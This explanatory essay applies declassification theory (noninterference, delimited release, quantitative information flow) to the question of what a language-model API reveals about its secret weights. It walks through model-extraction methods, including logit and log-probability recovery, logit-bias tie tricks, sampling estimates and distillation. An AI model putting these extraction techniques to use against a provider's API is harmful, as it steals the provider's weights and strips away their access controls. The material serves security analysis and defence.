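# What a model-serving API may release: declassification policies and the secrecy of model weights

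## What is a declassification policy, and why does a model server need one?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its output. They keep the weights secret partly for commercial reasons, since training is expensive and a rival who held the weights would have the product without paying to train it. They also do it for safety, since an attacker who knows a model's internals can attack it more easily. OpenAI gave both reasons in 2023 when it withheld even the size of GPT-4 (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*).

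But the server computes its answers from the weights, so the answers carry some information about them. The provider must release answers to sell its service, so it needs a rule for what the server may release.

In computer security, this kind of exception to secrecy is called declassification, the deliberate release of some information derived from a secret. A declassification policy is the rule that governs the release. The idea comes from language-based security, the branch of computer security concerned with stating and checking secrecy rules for programs. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands (2009) give the standard classification of these policies, by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when.

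### One request, from prompt to token

A request starts with a prompt, p. The server cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues write everything that happens next, up to the choice of the next token, in one line:

f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here g stands for nearly the whole model. It turns the prompt into the hidden state g(p), a vector of h numbers. The last layer is the output projection matrix W, which has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the h numbers. Multiplying W by g(p) gives l logits, one raw score per token. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. Meta's LLaMA models have 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, and GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving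 probabilities that add up to one. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The server appends that token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

If a toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their logarithms, the log-probabilities, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the logits each shifted down by the same amount.

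The provider could release the result of any of these steps. Text-generation APIs withhold the hidden state, but many providers also sell embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of an input text and are commonly made by pooling a model's hidden states. Text-generation APIs also withhold the full list of logits. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned it. Some APIs do return log-probabilities. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its main API calls, documents an option to return the log-probability of each output token and of up to 20 of the most likely candidates at each position. Google Cloud documents a similar option and recommends it for debugging and for gauging a model's confidence. The final step produces the token itself, which APIs ordinarily return. Models that reason before they answer also generate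 tokens for that reasoning, called a reasoning trace, which the provider can show, summarise or hide.

Callers can also adjust the computation. With a logit bias, the caller adds a number to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and the extremes in effect ban a token or force it. In the toy example, a bias of 2 on the third token raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.42. Temperature divides all the logits before the softmax, so a low setting makes the most likely token even more likely (at 0.5, the first token goes from 0.67 to 0.87) and a high one makes the probabilities more even. Top_p limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. A caller can ask for up to 128 separate completions of one prompt per request, and can repeat the request.

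Fine-tuning goes further than any of these. The customer supplies training data, the provider continues training the model on it and hosts the result, and the customer then queries a model whose weights its data helped shape.

### Why total secrecy fails

The strictest rule a provider could adopt is noninterference, which requires that public outputs not depend on the secret at all. For a model server, the secret is the full set of weights, θ, which includes W. Because the sampler is random, noninterference means that for every prompt p and any two sets of weights θ and θ′, the server must return each possible output with the same probability under θ as under θ′.

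No useful API satisfies noninterference. When asked to correct a French sentence, a server loaded with trained weights returns French, while the same server loaded with random numbers returns noise. If it gave the same answer in both cases, its weights would make no difference to its output, and nobody would buy or steal them. Releasing less information doesn't solve the problem. Even an API that returned only "yes" or "no" would violate the rule if a single "yes" would have been a "no" under other weights, because noninterference makes no allowance for small leaks.

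The difficulty predates language models. Sabelfeld and Sands give three everyday programs that have to leak information to work. One computes the average salary from a secret database of salaries. Another checks passwords, and even a failed log-in reveals that the string tried is not the password. The third sells information, releasing a secret once the buyer has paid. Noninterference rejects all three, even though each does what its owner wants.

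What the owner has to worry about is whether somebody can get more out of the mechanism than was intended: one person's salary from the average, or the purchased secret before the money arrives. Of the three, the password check is closest to a model server. Its caller chooses the question, each answer gives away a little, and nothing in the program itself stops the caller from asking again. (Real log-in pages limit the number of attempts for just this reason.)

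A declassification policy relaxes noninterference at chosen points and leaves it in force everywhere else. It often does this by listing escape hatches, which are expressions over the secret whose values may be released. The four dimensions are different ways to specify the chosen points.

- *What* concerns the information itself, or merely its quantity. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, the company tells them to remove the log-probability options from any request that has reasoning switched on. GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, has no setting that switches reasoning off; the cheaper GPT-6 Luna does. OpenAI presents this as a compatibility matter and gives no security reason, but it works as a release rule all the same.
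- *Who* concerns control over the release. Since May 2026 OpenAI has refused new fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one before, so the provider decides who may obtain a variant, while the customers it admits still decide what data goes into theirs.
- *Where* concerns the part of the system that may release. A provider could allow only the code after the sampler to write to the caller, which would leave a hidden state no route out through, say, a debugging tool.
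- *When* ties release to a time or to some earlier event, such as a confirmed payment. On January 6, 2027 OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers too, though it will go on serving their existing variants until it retires the base models.

A policy that is strict on one dimension and silent on another can fail completely. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase, for its logs. The rule limits how many digits are released but not who chooses them. An attacker who can choose them asks for four different digits each time and has all sixteen after four purchases. The API's callers are in the attacker's position by design, because they write the prompts and can also adjust the scores with a logit bias. A limit of 20 log-probabilities per token looks tight for one request, but we can infer very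 little from it about how much a million well-chosen requests would reveal in total.

### Parameter recovery and distillation

Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "why" as a further dimension but decided against it, reasoning that the reasons for a release belong to the design stage, before anyone writes code. That stage is important for a model server because "the secrecy of the weights" can mean protection against either of two losses.

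One is parameter recovery, in which an outsider learns the numerical values of some or all of the weights. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes the basic limits on it. Exact recovery from outputs alone is impossible for many networks, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, doubling all the weights and the bias that feed a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the outputs unchanged. So does reordering the units within a layer. No query can detect these changes, which are called symmetries, so an attacker can at most learn which family of equivalent networks the secret one belongs to.

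Even that can be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that return nonzero outputs on only a tiny fraction of their possible inputs, and the number of queries needed to find that fraction grows exponentially with the network's width. These networks are deliberate worst cases. For easier two-layer networks, the same researchers recovered the weights directly, given high-precision outputs. Carlini and colleagues explain why these methods do not carry over to production language models. Such models take in discrete tokens, whereas the methods need inputs that can be changed by tiny amounts. The models also contain components that the methods cannot handle, are orders of magnitude larger, and have APIs that return numbers of limited precision. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, still judged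 complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, but warned that attackers can recover individual components.

The other loss is distillation, in which an attacker trains another model on the secret model's outputs so that it gains similar abilities. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the attacker writes prompts that exercise the abilities it wants, collects the answers through the API, and trains its own model to match those answers as closely as possible when given the same prompts. The attacker doesn't need to know any of the original's weights, and its own model can have a different size and design. According to their survey, such copies have matched or even overtaken leading commercial models on some benchmarks. These results call for some caution, because a benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks, and Zhao and colleagues note that some of the allegations against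 particular developers are contested.

Researchers classify the two losses differently. Zhao and colleagues treat parameter recovery as one kind of "functionality extraction", alongside the copying of behaviour. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying language models' ability to grade answers, puts the extraction of functionality and the extraction of components in separate categories. Separating them is better for a release policy, because each loss can happen without the other. Carlini and colleagues recovered the output projection matrix of two OpenAI models through the API, but that matrix is a small part of each model and cannot write a sentence by itself. A distiller ends up with a working model and may know nothing about the original's weights. Rounding or withholding the log-probabilities makes it harder to solve for W, but a distiller can still train on the text.

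A good enough copy also causes most of the damage that a provider fears from theft. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, points out that whoever holds an extracted model can study it offline, fine-tune it for harmful purposes and use it to prepare further attacks, without the original's access controls or usage limits. The copy only has to be close enough for the copier's purpose, so it doesn't need the original's exact weights.

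### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two aims of copying a model. Accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct answer on some task. Fidelity is the probability that the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong, on a chosen range of inputs. Suppose the original gets 90 of 100 questions right. A copy that answers all 100 correctly has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 90%. A copy that gives the same 100 answers as the original, including the ten mistakes, has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%. The two aims therefore conflict whenever the original is imperfect. A copy with perfect fidelity on every possible input, which is called functional equivalence, makes all of the original's errors.

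Whether an attacker wants accuracy or fidelity depends on the motive. A competitor who wants to sell a similar service wants accuracy and would prefer not to copy the original's mistakes. Someone preparing an attack on the original wants fidelity, since an input that fools a faithful copy will probably fool the original too. Jagielski and colleagues call these motives theft and reconnaissance.

Accuracy is the easier target, and distillation suits it. High fidelity is hard to reach by training alone. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had the original's complete training data and training settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time. Jagielski and colleagues also point to a theoretical result for deep networks with random weights, under which the number of samples the usual learning algorithms need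 grows exponentially with depth. Trained models are not random networks, so this result suggests that copying them with high fidelity is hard but doesn't guarantee it. Recovering the weights directly, where possible, avoids the problem and gives a functionally equivalent copy.

### What the caller sees

A declassification policy governs the outputs that a provider means to send, so analysis of the policy assumes that a caller sees only those outputs. Carlini and colleagues make the same assumption for their attack, treating the API as a perfect oracle that returns an answer y to a prompt p and reveals nothing about the model beyond what follows from p and y. The assumption excludes leaks through response times, server logs and other implementation details, as well as theft of the weight file.

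Real servers leak in these ways. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier work in which an attacker who ran code on the same machine as a language model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. By default, OpenAI pads streamed answers with random characters to even out the size of each message, as a precaution against eavesdroppers on the network. Choosing which log-probabilities or embeddings to release cannot close these leaks, so they need separate defences.

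## What does a policy permit once outputs may depend on the weights?

A provider that gives up noninterference has to specify how far its outputs may depend on the weights. The "what" dimension offers a precise way to do this, starting from the values of a secret that an observer cannot tell apart.

### Knowledge as groups of possible secrets

Sabelfeld and Sands describe an attacker's knowledge with an equivalence relation, which sorts the possible values of the secret into groups. Two values share a group if the attacker cannot tell them apart, so smaller groups mean more knowledge. If the secret is a whole number, an attacker who knows nothing about it has a single group containing every number (a relation they name All). An attacker who knows only whether the number is odd or even has two groups (Parity) and cannot tell 4 from 10. An attacker who knows the number exactly has one group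 per number (Id, for identity).

To show that a program leaks nothing beyond parity, it is enough to suppose that the attacker already knows the parity and to check that the output adds nothing. If s(m) is the visible output when the secret is m, the check is:

if m and n are both odd or both even, then s(m) = s(n)

Noninterference is the same check with All in place of Parity, so it requires s(m) = s(n) for every m and n. For a model server, the possible secrets are the possible settings of the weights θ. There are finitely many, because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits.

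These groups describe what a system can reveal. *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic, 2011) represents what one attacker has learned so far as the set of starting states that fit all the outputs up to that point, assuming the attacker forgets nothing. This suits a server that always returns the most likely token, since each answer rules out every θ that would have produced a different one. It suits a sampling server badly, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so no answer completely rules out any θ unless the server cuts off the unlikely tokens. The caller's knowledge is then a probability for each θ, and each answer raises some of these probabilities and lowers others.

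### Delimited release and the serving policy

Sabelfeld and Myers introduced delimited release in *A Model for Delimited Information Release* (2004). The policy lists expressions, called escape hatches, whose values a program may reveal. A program satisfies the policy if any two starting states that differ only in their secrets, and give every escape hatch the same value, lead to the same public outputs. If the only escape hatch is h × h, a program may print the square of the secret h, but it may not print anything that distinguishes h = 3 from h = −3.

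An escape hatch can also combine secret and public values. In one of Sabelfeld and Sands's examples, the expression is h × l, where h is secret and l is public. It releases h when l is not zero and nothing when l is zero. A model server similarly combines secret weights with a prompt that the caller wrote.

Let T(θ, x, r) be the reply that a model with weights θ gives to prompt x when the sampler draws the random numbers r. Both θ and r are secret. The serving policy has one escape hatch, T(θ, x, r), which is the model's output on prompt x. Delimited release then puts this condition on the server:

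if T(θ, x, r) = T(θ′, x, r′), the server must send the caller the same thing in both cases

The server may send only what is determined by the prompt and the reply. It may send the reply itself or a count of the reply's tokens. It must not send the weight file, and it must not attach log-probabilities, because two sets of weights can produce the same reply with different probabilities.

Programmers have some tools for enforcing rules like this. In *Type-based Declassification for Free*, Ngo, Naumann and Rezk (2020) assign each secret a declassification function, such as "remainder after division by 2". The program can store the secret and pass it around, but can read it only through that function. An ordinary type checker enforces the restriction by confirming, before the program runs, that every operation receives the right kind of data. For a model server, the function would run the model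 on a prompt and sample a reply. The method covers small formal languages with integer secrets, so applying it to a real inference system would take considerably more work.

### Free choice of prompts

The serving policy is quite strict for a single request, but the caller can send more prompts, and each prompt groups the possible settings of the weights differently, according to the answers they give. Two settings that give the same answer about French grammar may give different answers about chess. A caller who has seen both answers can distinguish any two settings that differ on either prompt.

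In *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni determine the limit of what an adversary can learn through repeated queries. They study a system that holds a secret, answers queries, possibly with some randomness, and keeps no memory from one query to the next. The adversary chooses each query based on earlier answers. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that some strategy can distinguish two secrets if and only if at least one query gives different distributions of answers for them. Secrets that cannot be distinguished form a group, and the most an adversary can ever learn depends only on these groups. One of their examples is an encryption device f(k, m), with a fixed secret key k and a message m that the attacker picks. A model server has the same form, with the weights as the key and the prompt as the message.

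Under the serving policy, a caller who chooses prompts freely may learn everything that the model's input-output function determines. The policy keeps secret only which of a family of symmetric weight settings the model uses, such as settings that differ in the last layer but give the same probabilities. This protects very little, because any of those settings would serve a thief exactly as well as the original. A distiller wants to copy the input-output function itself, so a policy on the "what" dimension alone does nothing to prevent distillation.

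The policy permits this knowledge, but an attacker may not be able to compute it. For example, a few messages and their encrypted forms are usually enough to determine a cipher's key in principle, but nobody knows a practical way to find the key of a good cipher. Sabelfeld and Sands classify limits on the attacker's computing time under "when" information is released.

Randomness in the answers slows the caller down without changing the final groups. In an example from Boreale and Pampaloni, an attacker tries to find one man's record among ten in a hospital table by asking two questions about his postcode, age or discharge date. With truthful answers, one questioning strategy yields an average of 2.45 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify him. If the source adds −1, 0 or 1 at random to the age, the average falls to 2.31. An attacker who could keep asking would average out the noise, and a caller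 who samples the same prompt many times can do the same.

It also matters whether the caller can adapt each query to earlier answers. In another of Boreale and Pampaloni's examples, one of N envelopes contains a secret and all the others contain the number of the right envelope. Someone who can read each envelope before choosing the next needs to open at most two, while someone following a fixed list may need to open N − 1. They prove that a fixed list can always match an adaptive strategy, but it may have to be longer by a factor of up to the number of different queries in that strategy. That increase is acceptable for a database with three possible questions. A language model with a 100,000-token vocabulary has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, so a provider that tests its server on a fixed set of prompts learns rather little about what an adaptive caller could extract.

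A provider also cannot expect to calculate the worst case in general. Boreale and Pampaloni show that, for systems described by compact formulas, deciding whether even one query can leak anything about a one-bit secret is NP-hard, so the problem has no known efficient general solution. Their proof uses a system whose answer depends on the secret only if the query solves a logic puzzle, so finding a leak means solving the puzzle. The worst-case networks of Jagielski and colleagues are hard to probe for a similar reason.

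### Invertible functions

Delimited release uses escape hatches only to sort secrets into groups, so two expressions that produce the same groups amount to the same policy. If f is invertible, f(h) and h produce the same groups, so a policy that releases f(h) also permits the release of h. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that a program that declassifies f(h) and then prints h passes the test.

This causes a problem for policies that list encrypted data as an escape hatch. Suppose a provider stores an encrypted backup of its weights with an outside company and writes "the weights encrypted under key k" into its policy. For a fixed key, different weight files have different encrypted forms, so the policy also permits the server to publish the plain weights, which the provider did not intend. Hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, cause a similar problem. If a policy releases the hash of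 a password and no other password has that hash, the policy also allows the program to print the password. Encrypted data and hashes are safe to release because they are hard to reverse, but delimited release does not take that difficulty into account.

### A weight between 0 and 15

The same gap appears in interfaces that use no cryptography. Suppose a model has one secret weight w, a whole number from 0 to 15, and the caller chooses x.

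Suppose the weight w is an integer from 0 to 15 and the server answers whether w is at least x. If w is 11, a caller can ask about 8 (yes), 12 (no), 10 (yes) and 11 (yes), which narrows the candidates from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Four queries are enough to find any weight in this range. If the server instead returns the score w·x, one query is enough, because the caller can send x = 1 and get back 11.

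Sabelfeld and Sands discuss an even slower interface, which tests whether the secret equals a value the caller supplies. Finding our weight this way takes 15 queries in the worst case, and 8.4 on average if all 16 values are equally likely.

| What the server returns | Queries for 16 possible values | Queries for 65,536 possible values |
|---|---|---|
| The score w·x | 1 | 1 |
| Whether w is at least x | 4 | 16 |
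| Whether w equals x | up to 15 | up to 65,535 |

If the caller may choose any x, all three interfaces end with every value in its own group, so the three policies are identical as statements about what the caller may know. Sabelfeld and Sands make this point about the equality test, which in principle reveals the whole secret, but much more slowly than releasing it directly. They note that relaxed noninterference, a policy by Li and Zdancewic, can distinguish such cases because it compares escape hatches partly by how they are written. But they say it's unclear what guarantee this gives, and they treat the speed of a leak as part of the "when" dimension.

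On paper, a server that answered only "are your weights exactly these?" would have the same policy as a server that gives the weights away. For real models, though, giving the weights away reveals them far faster than answering guesses. The server that only answers guesses would be safe in practice, because no caller would ever guess billions of weights correctly.

### Counting bits

Quantitative information flow measures the size of a leak, usually in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Sabelfeld and Sands treat "how much" as a simplified version of "what". In the simplest case, "how much" records only the number of groups, not which secrets are in them.

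A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 100,000 possible messages, so it can carry at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. On average it carries no more than its entropy, which measures how unpredictable the token is to the caller beforehand. If the caller gives one token a 99% chance and a single alternative 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

Part of the entropy may come from the sampler and have nothing to do with the weights. Boreale and Pampaloni define a leak as the average fall in the adversary's uncertainty about the secret. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty, the leak from a token Y is:

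I(θ; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | θ)

H(Y) is the token's entropy for the caller, and H(Y | θ) is its entropy for someone who knows the weights. In the toy model with token probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a sampled token has an entropy of 1.2 bits. A caller who knows those three probabilities learns nothing about the weights from the sample, because all 1.2 bits come from the sampler's randomness.

These bounds add up over a conversation. A 500-token reply carries at most about 8,300 bits. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits, so a caller who started out knowing nothing about the weights would need at least 960 million tokens to learn all of them, or roughly one token per weight. An attacker who knows what trained weights typically look like needs to learn fewer bits, but most tokens are fairly predictable and carry far less than 16.6 bits.

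The bounds are averages over the possible answers, and a single answer can reveal more. The one-bit answer "yes" to "is w equal to 11?" reveals all four bits of w, although the question leaks 0.34 bits on average. An average can therefore hide a serious risk. For example, suppose two programs each handle a secret of 80 random bits. The first always prints the last 10 bits. The second prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise prints nothing. Measured by entropy, they leak almost the same amount, 10 bits and 10.2 bits. But someone who sees the output and then guesses the secret has one chance in 2⁷⁰ of being right with the first program, and about one in eight with the second.

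Smith (2011) surveys a theory that deals with such cases by measuring how easily an adversary could guess the secret in one try. By this measure, called min-entropy leakage, the first program leaks 10 bits and the second leaks 77. A token can still leak at most 16.6 bits, which now means that it can multiply the overall chance of a correct guess by at most 100,000.

None of these figures shows which bits leak. Boreale and Pampaloni's framework can partly show this because it accepts other measures of uncertainty, including the variance of a numerical secret. If w is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 15, its variance is 21.25. Learning whether w is at least 8 gives the caller one bit and cuts the variance to 5.25. Learning whether w is odd also gives one bit, but the variance only falls to 21. The first bit is clearly much more useful to an attacker who would settle for an approximate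 weight.

How much a bit matters also depends on which loss the provider fears. A thousand random digits and a thousand tokens of worked solutions to hard problems have the same ceiling of 16,600 bits, but only the solutions would be useful to a distiller. Boreale and Pampaloni show that each of their measures of uncertainty corresponds to somebody's expected loss, so a provider could in theory choose a measure that fits its concern. For parameter recovery, that might be the error in the attacker's best estimate of the weights. Distillation is harder to handle this way because the natural measure would be the quality of the best model a caller could train on the answers, which depends on the caller's training methods as much as on the answers.

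### Limits on accumulated knowledge

A provider could limit the caller's total knowledge rather than what each answer reveals. In *Anosy*, Guria, Vazou and colleagues (2022) built a tool that enforces such a policy. It tracks which secrets still fit the answers released so far, and before each new release it checks whether enough of them would remain.

In their example, the secret is a user's location on a grid, and an app asks whether the user is within 100 units of a restaurant, measured along the grid lines. The policy requires that more than 100 locations remain possible. Suppose the user is within range of (200, 200). The app may then ask about (300, 200), because the two ranges overlap widely. It may not ask about (400, 200), because that range meets the first only at (300, 200), so a second "yes" would reveal the location. Asking about (200, 200) or (400, 200) alone would be harmless,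 so a rule that checked each question separately would allow both.

Calculating the exact set of remaining secrets is hard in general, so Anosy looks for a rectangle that fits inside it. If the rectangle contains more than 100 points, so does the true set. For a "yes" at (200, 200), the true set is a diamond of 20,201 points, and the rectangle covers 6,837 of them. Several rectangles together approximate the set more accurately. In the tests by Guria and colleagues, single rectangles allowed at most 7 queries before a violation, and combinations allowed up to 14.

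A rule that at least four candidates must remain does separate the three interfaces when the weight is between 0 and 15. It allows two rounds of halving and rejects a third. It rejects the equality test from the start, because a "yes" would leave one candidate, and it rejects the score for any x other than zero. The tool has to consider every possible answer, not just the true one, because refusing only when the true answer revealed too much would itself give the caller information about the weight.

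A model server would struggle to use this method. Anosy handles yes/no questions about secrets made of integers, while a language model has billions of weights and about 100,000 possible answers at each step. If the server samples its tokens, counting candidates doesn't work, because almost every setting of the weights remains possible after any answer. Callers who pool their answers would also know more than the server has recorded for any one account. A limit on the total a caller may learn eventually forces the server to stop answering, which may be tolerable for an app that needs a few facts about a location, but customers pay a model provider to keep answering.

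### Testing the serving policy

Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles as sanity checks for definitions of secure release. They treat failing one as a sign of a possible weakness, though they don't claim that every policy must satisfy all four. Delimited release satisfies three of them, so the serving policy does too.

Semantic consistency requires that replacing code with equivalent code not change whether a program is judged secure, as long as neither piece contains a declassification. An engineer can therefore swap in a faster, equivalent routine for multiplying matrices without making a secure server insecure. The principle doesn't cover a routine that rounds numbers differently, because that routine isn't exactly equivalent.

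According to the conservativity principle, a policy with no escape hatches should be the same as noninterference. If the provider deletes the serving policy's only escape hatch, the policy has no expression left that distinguishes one θ from another, so the server must behave identically for every θ.

Monotonicity of release means that adding an escape hatch can never make a secure program insecure. This is because a new escape hatch splits the groups further and leaves fewer pairs of settings to compare. If the provider adds one for embeddings, a server that returns only text still passes, but passing then guarantees less. If θ itself is an escape hatch, every server passes, including one that publishes the weight file.

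Delimited release violates the principle of non-occlusion, which says that a permitted release must not hide a different leak. It collects escape hatches from the whole program, including code that never runs. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a program that prints h × h directly, while the instruction to declassify h × h is in a branch that the program can never reach. Delimited release still accepts this program. In a model server, the unreachable branch could be an old debugging feature that declassifies hidden states but that nobody can call. Because that feature is in the code, delimited release would accept the server even if a live part of it leaked hidden states to customers.

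The provider can avoid this by listing the escape hatches in a separate document, so that stray code cannot extend the list. It can also tie each release to a place in the program, as *Localized Delimited Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) does by combining limits on "what" is released with limits on "where".

How the provider writes the escape hatch poses a similar danger. The serving policy releases the output on the prompt in the current request. If it released the outputs on all prompts, a single reply could contain anything that the whole input-output function determines. The server could then respond to the prompt "hello" with a complete set of working weights, in a standard form that conceals only which of the symmetry-equivalent sets it uses, and still comply with the policy.

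A policy can satisfy the other three principles (semantic consistency, conservativity and monotonicity of release) and still fail to protect the weights. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a naive policy that satisfies all three. It accepts a program if any two runs either look the same from outside or include at least one declassification. Under this policy, a server that declassified one token could send the weights along with it.

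### Noninterference for training data

Earlier work applying noninterference to machine learning has mostly aimed to protect training data. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023), Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues consider a company that trains a coding assistant on all its repositories, although each employee may read only some of them. They divide the data into security domains. Their definition of noninterference requires that if two datasets agree on every domain a user may read, the models trained on them give that user the same distribution of outputs for every query.

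To meet this definition, the system trains a separate small module, called an expert, on each domain. When a query arrives, it picks the most relevant experts among those the user may access and combines their results, without using information from any other domain. This avoids training a separate model for every combination of permissions, which could require 2^m models for m domains. Compared with training on public data alone, accuracy (measured by how well the model predicts text) improved by 38% on a text dataset and by 44% to 62% on code, with 1.9% overhead.

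*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar definition for groups of users, who may only benefit from documents that everyone in the group can read. The attacker in the paper has full access to the model's parameters, whereas at a model API the parameters are the secret. The best of the designs compared leaves private documents out of training and looks them up when a user asks a question.

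They also connect noninterference to differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one user's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If each user can read the data they contributed, noninterference is the case where ε and δ are both zero. For larger values, they treat differentially private training as a declassification because it lets the provider show the trained model to people who may not see the data. *Formalisation of Security for Federated Learning with DP and Attacker Advantage* (2025) extends this approach to federated learning, in which several devices train a shared model while keeping their data local. The secret is again the training data, in this case each device's dataset.

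Two papers deal with programs built around language models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) weakens the standard probabilistic definition of noninterference to allow for programs that may never finish. The two definitions coincide for programs that always finish, so a server that caps reply length can use the simpler one. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves noninterference for content excluded from a decision when the system chooses from a fixed list of actions. It makes no such claim for free text, and it describes the result as a property of that architecture that language models don't have automatically.

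Noninterference is achievable for training data because a model can answer a user without the data that user isn't allowed to see. It can answer an employee's question without another team's repositories, though perhaps less well, but it can't answer without its weights. The closest equivalent for weights is a model with separable parts. In the design by Tiwari and colleagues, a user's outputs don't depend on the experts that the user isn't allowed to access, so those experts' weights satisfy noninterference for that user, but the weights used to produce the outputs are still exposed.

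A policy that allowed a small leak, as differential privacy does, would still rule out a useful model. Suppose a provider required that the probability of each output differ by at most a factor of e, about 2.7, between any two settings of the weights. If the trained model corrected a French sentence properly 99% of the time, a model with random weights would have to do so at least 36% of the time.

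## What do sampled tokens alone reveal about the weights?

Releasing only text is the strictest policy that still leaves a provider something to sell. A caller who chooses prompts freely can still, in principle, learn the whole input-output function. The protection therefore depends on how slow and expensive that learning is, and on whether the attacker needs precise numbers or just useful answers.

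### Estimating one probability

Suppose a caller wants to know the probability p that the model follows a certain prompt with a certain token. If the API returns that token's log-probability, one request is enough. If it returns only text, the caller has to send the prompt n times, count how often the token comes up and divide by n. The standard error of this estimate, meaning the typical size of its error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error r, and rearranging gives the number of draws:

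n = (1 − p) / (p × r²)

For p = 0.01 and r = 10%, n is 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 9,900. An API that returns 128 completions per request would supply these samples in only 78 requests. Smaller probabilities and higher precision require far more samples.

| Probability of the token | Draws for a 10% error | Draws for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 1 million | about 100 million |
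| 0.000001 | about 100 million | about 10 billion |

Each set of draws provides estimates for all tokens at once, so the 9,900 draws also measure every token with a probability above 1% to within 10%. But in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the average probability is 0.00001, and measuring a probability that small to within 10% takes about 10 million draws. An attacker who wants the full list of logits needs that many draws or more for most of the list.

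*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives an example of a difference between models that sampled tokens rarely reveal. Two models have a vocabulary of two tokens. For some prompt, the first model's logits are 40 and 0, and the second model's are 40 and 20. The second token has a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁸ in the first model and 2 in a billion in the second, so a million draws from either will almost certainly show only the first token. Yet if all the logits are divided by 40, the first token's probability becomes 73% in the first model and 62% in the second. The logits of unlikely tokens depend on the weights as much as other logits do, but plain sampling rarely reveals them.

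### Temperature, top-k and deterministic decoding

The temperature setting T divides the logits, so the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens with logits a and b is e^((a − b)/T). A caller who knows T can estimate this ratio from draws, take its logarithm and multiply by T to get a − b. Temperature therefore hides nothing by itself, but it changes how many draws are needed to measure a given difference. Suppose there are only two tokens and the rarer one has a probability of one in a million at T = 1. Measuring the logit difference to within 0.1 takes about 100 million draws. At T = 2 the rarer token comes up about once in 1,000 draws, and about 400,000 draws are enough, even though multiplying by T doubles the error. With a full vocabulary the reduction is smaller, because a high temperature also makes the other unlikely tokens more common.

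Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. In the toy model with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, setting k to 2 gives 0.73, 0.27 and 0. A caller can still learn the ratio between the first two tokens from the draws, but learns only that the third scored lower. The cut-off also lets a caller rule out some settings of the weights completely, because any token that appears must be among the top k.

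With deterministic decoding, the server always returns the token with the highest logit, so repeating a prompt reveals nothing new. Researchers who study image classifiers call this the hard-label setting, because the attacker sees a label such as "dog" or "car" but no scores. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) treats it as the hardest of five settings for an attacker. In the easiest, the server returns every raw logit.

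The top token shows only that its logit is larger than the others. But at an input where the top token changes, two logits are equal, which gives an exact equation that the weights must satisfy. A caller who can set logit bias can create such ties on demand and work out logits from tokens alone. Without logit bias, the caller has to find ties by changing the input.

### Recovering small networks from labels

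Carlini, Chávez-Saab and their co-authors (a different team from the one that attacked OpenAI's models, though with the same lead author) showed that ties can be enough to determine all the weights of a small image classifier. Their attack relies on how a network of ReLU units divides the space of possible inputs into cells. Within a cell, each unit stays on or stays off, and the logits are linear functions of the input. The boundary between "dog" and "car" is therefore flat inside each cell, and it normally bends where it crosses into the next one, where the input to some unit is exactly zero.

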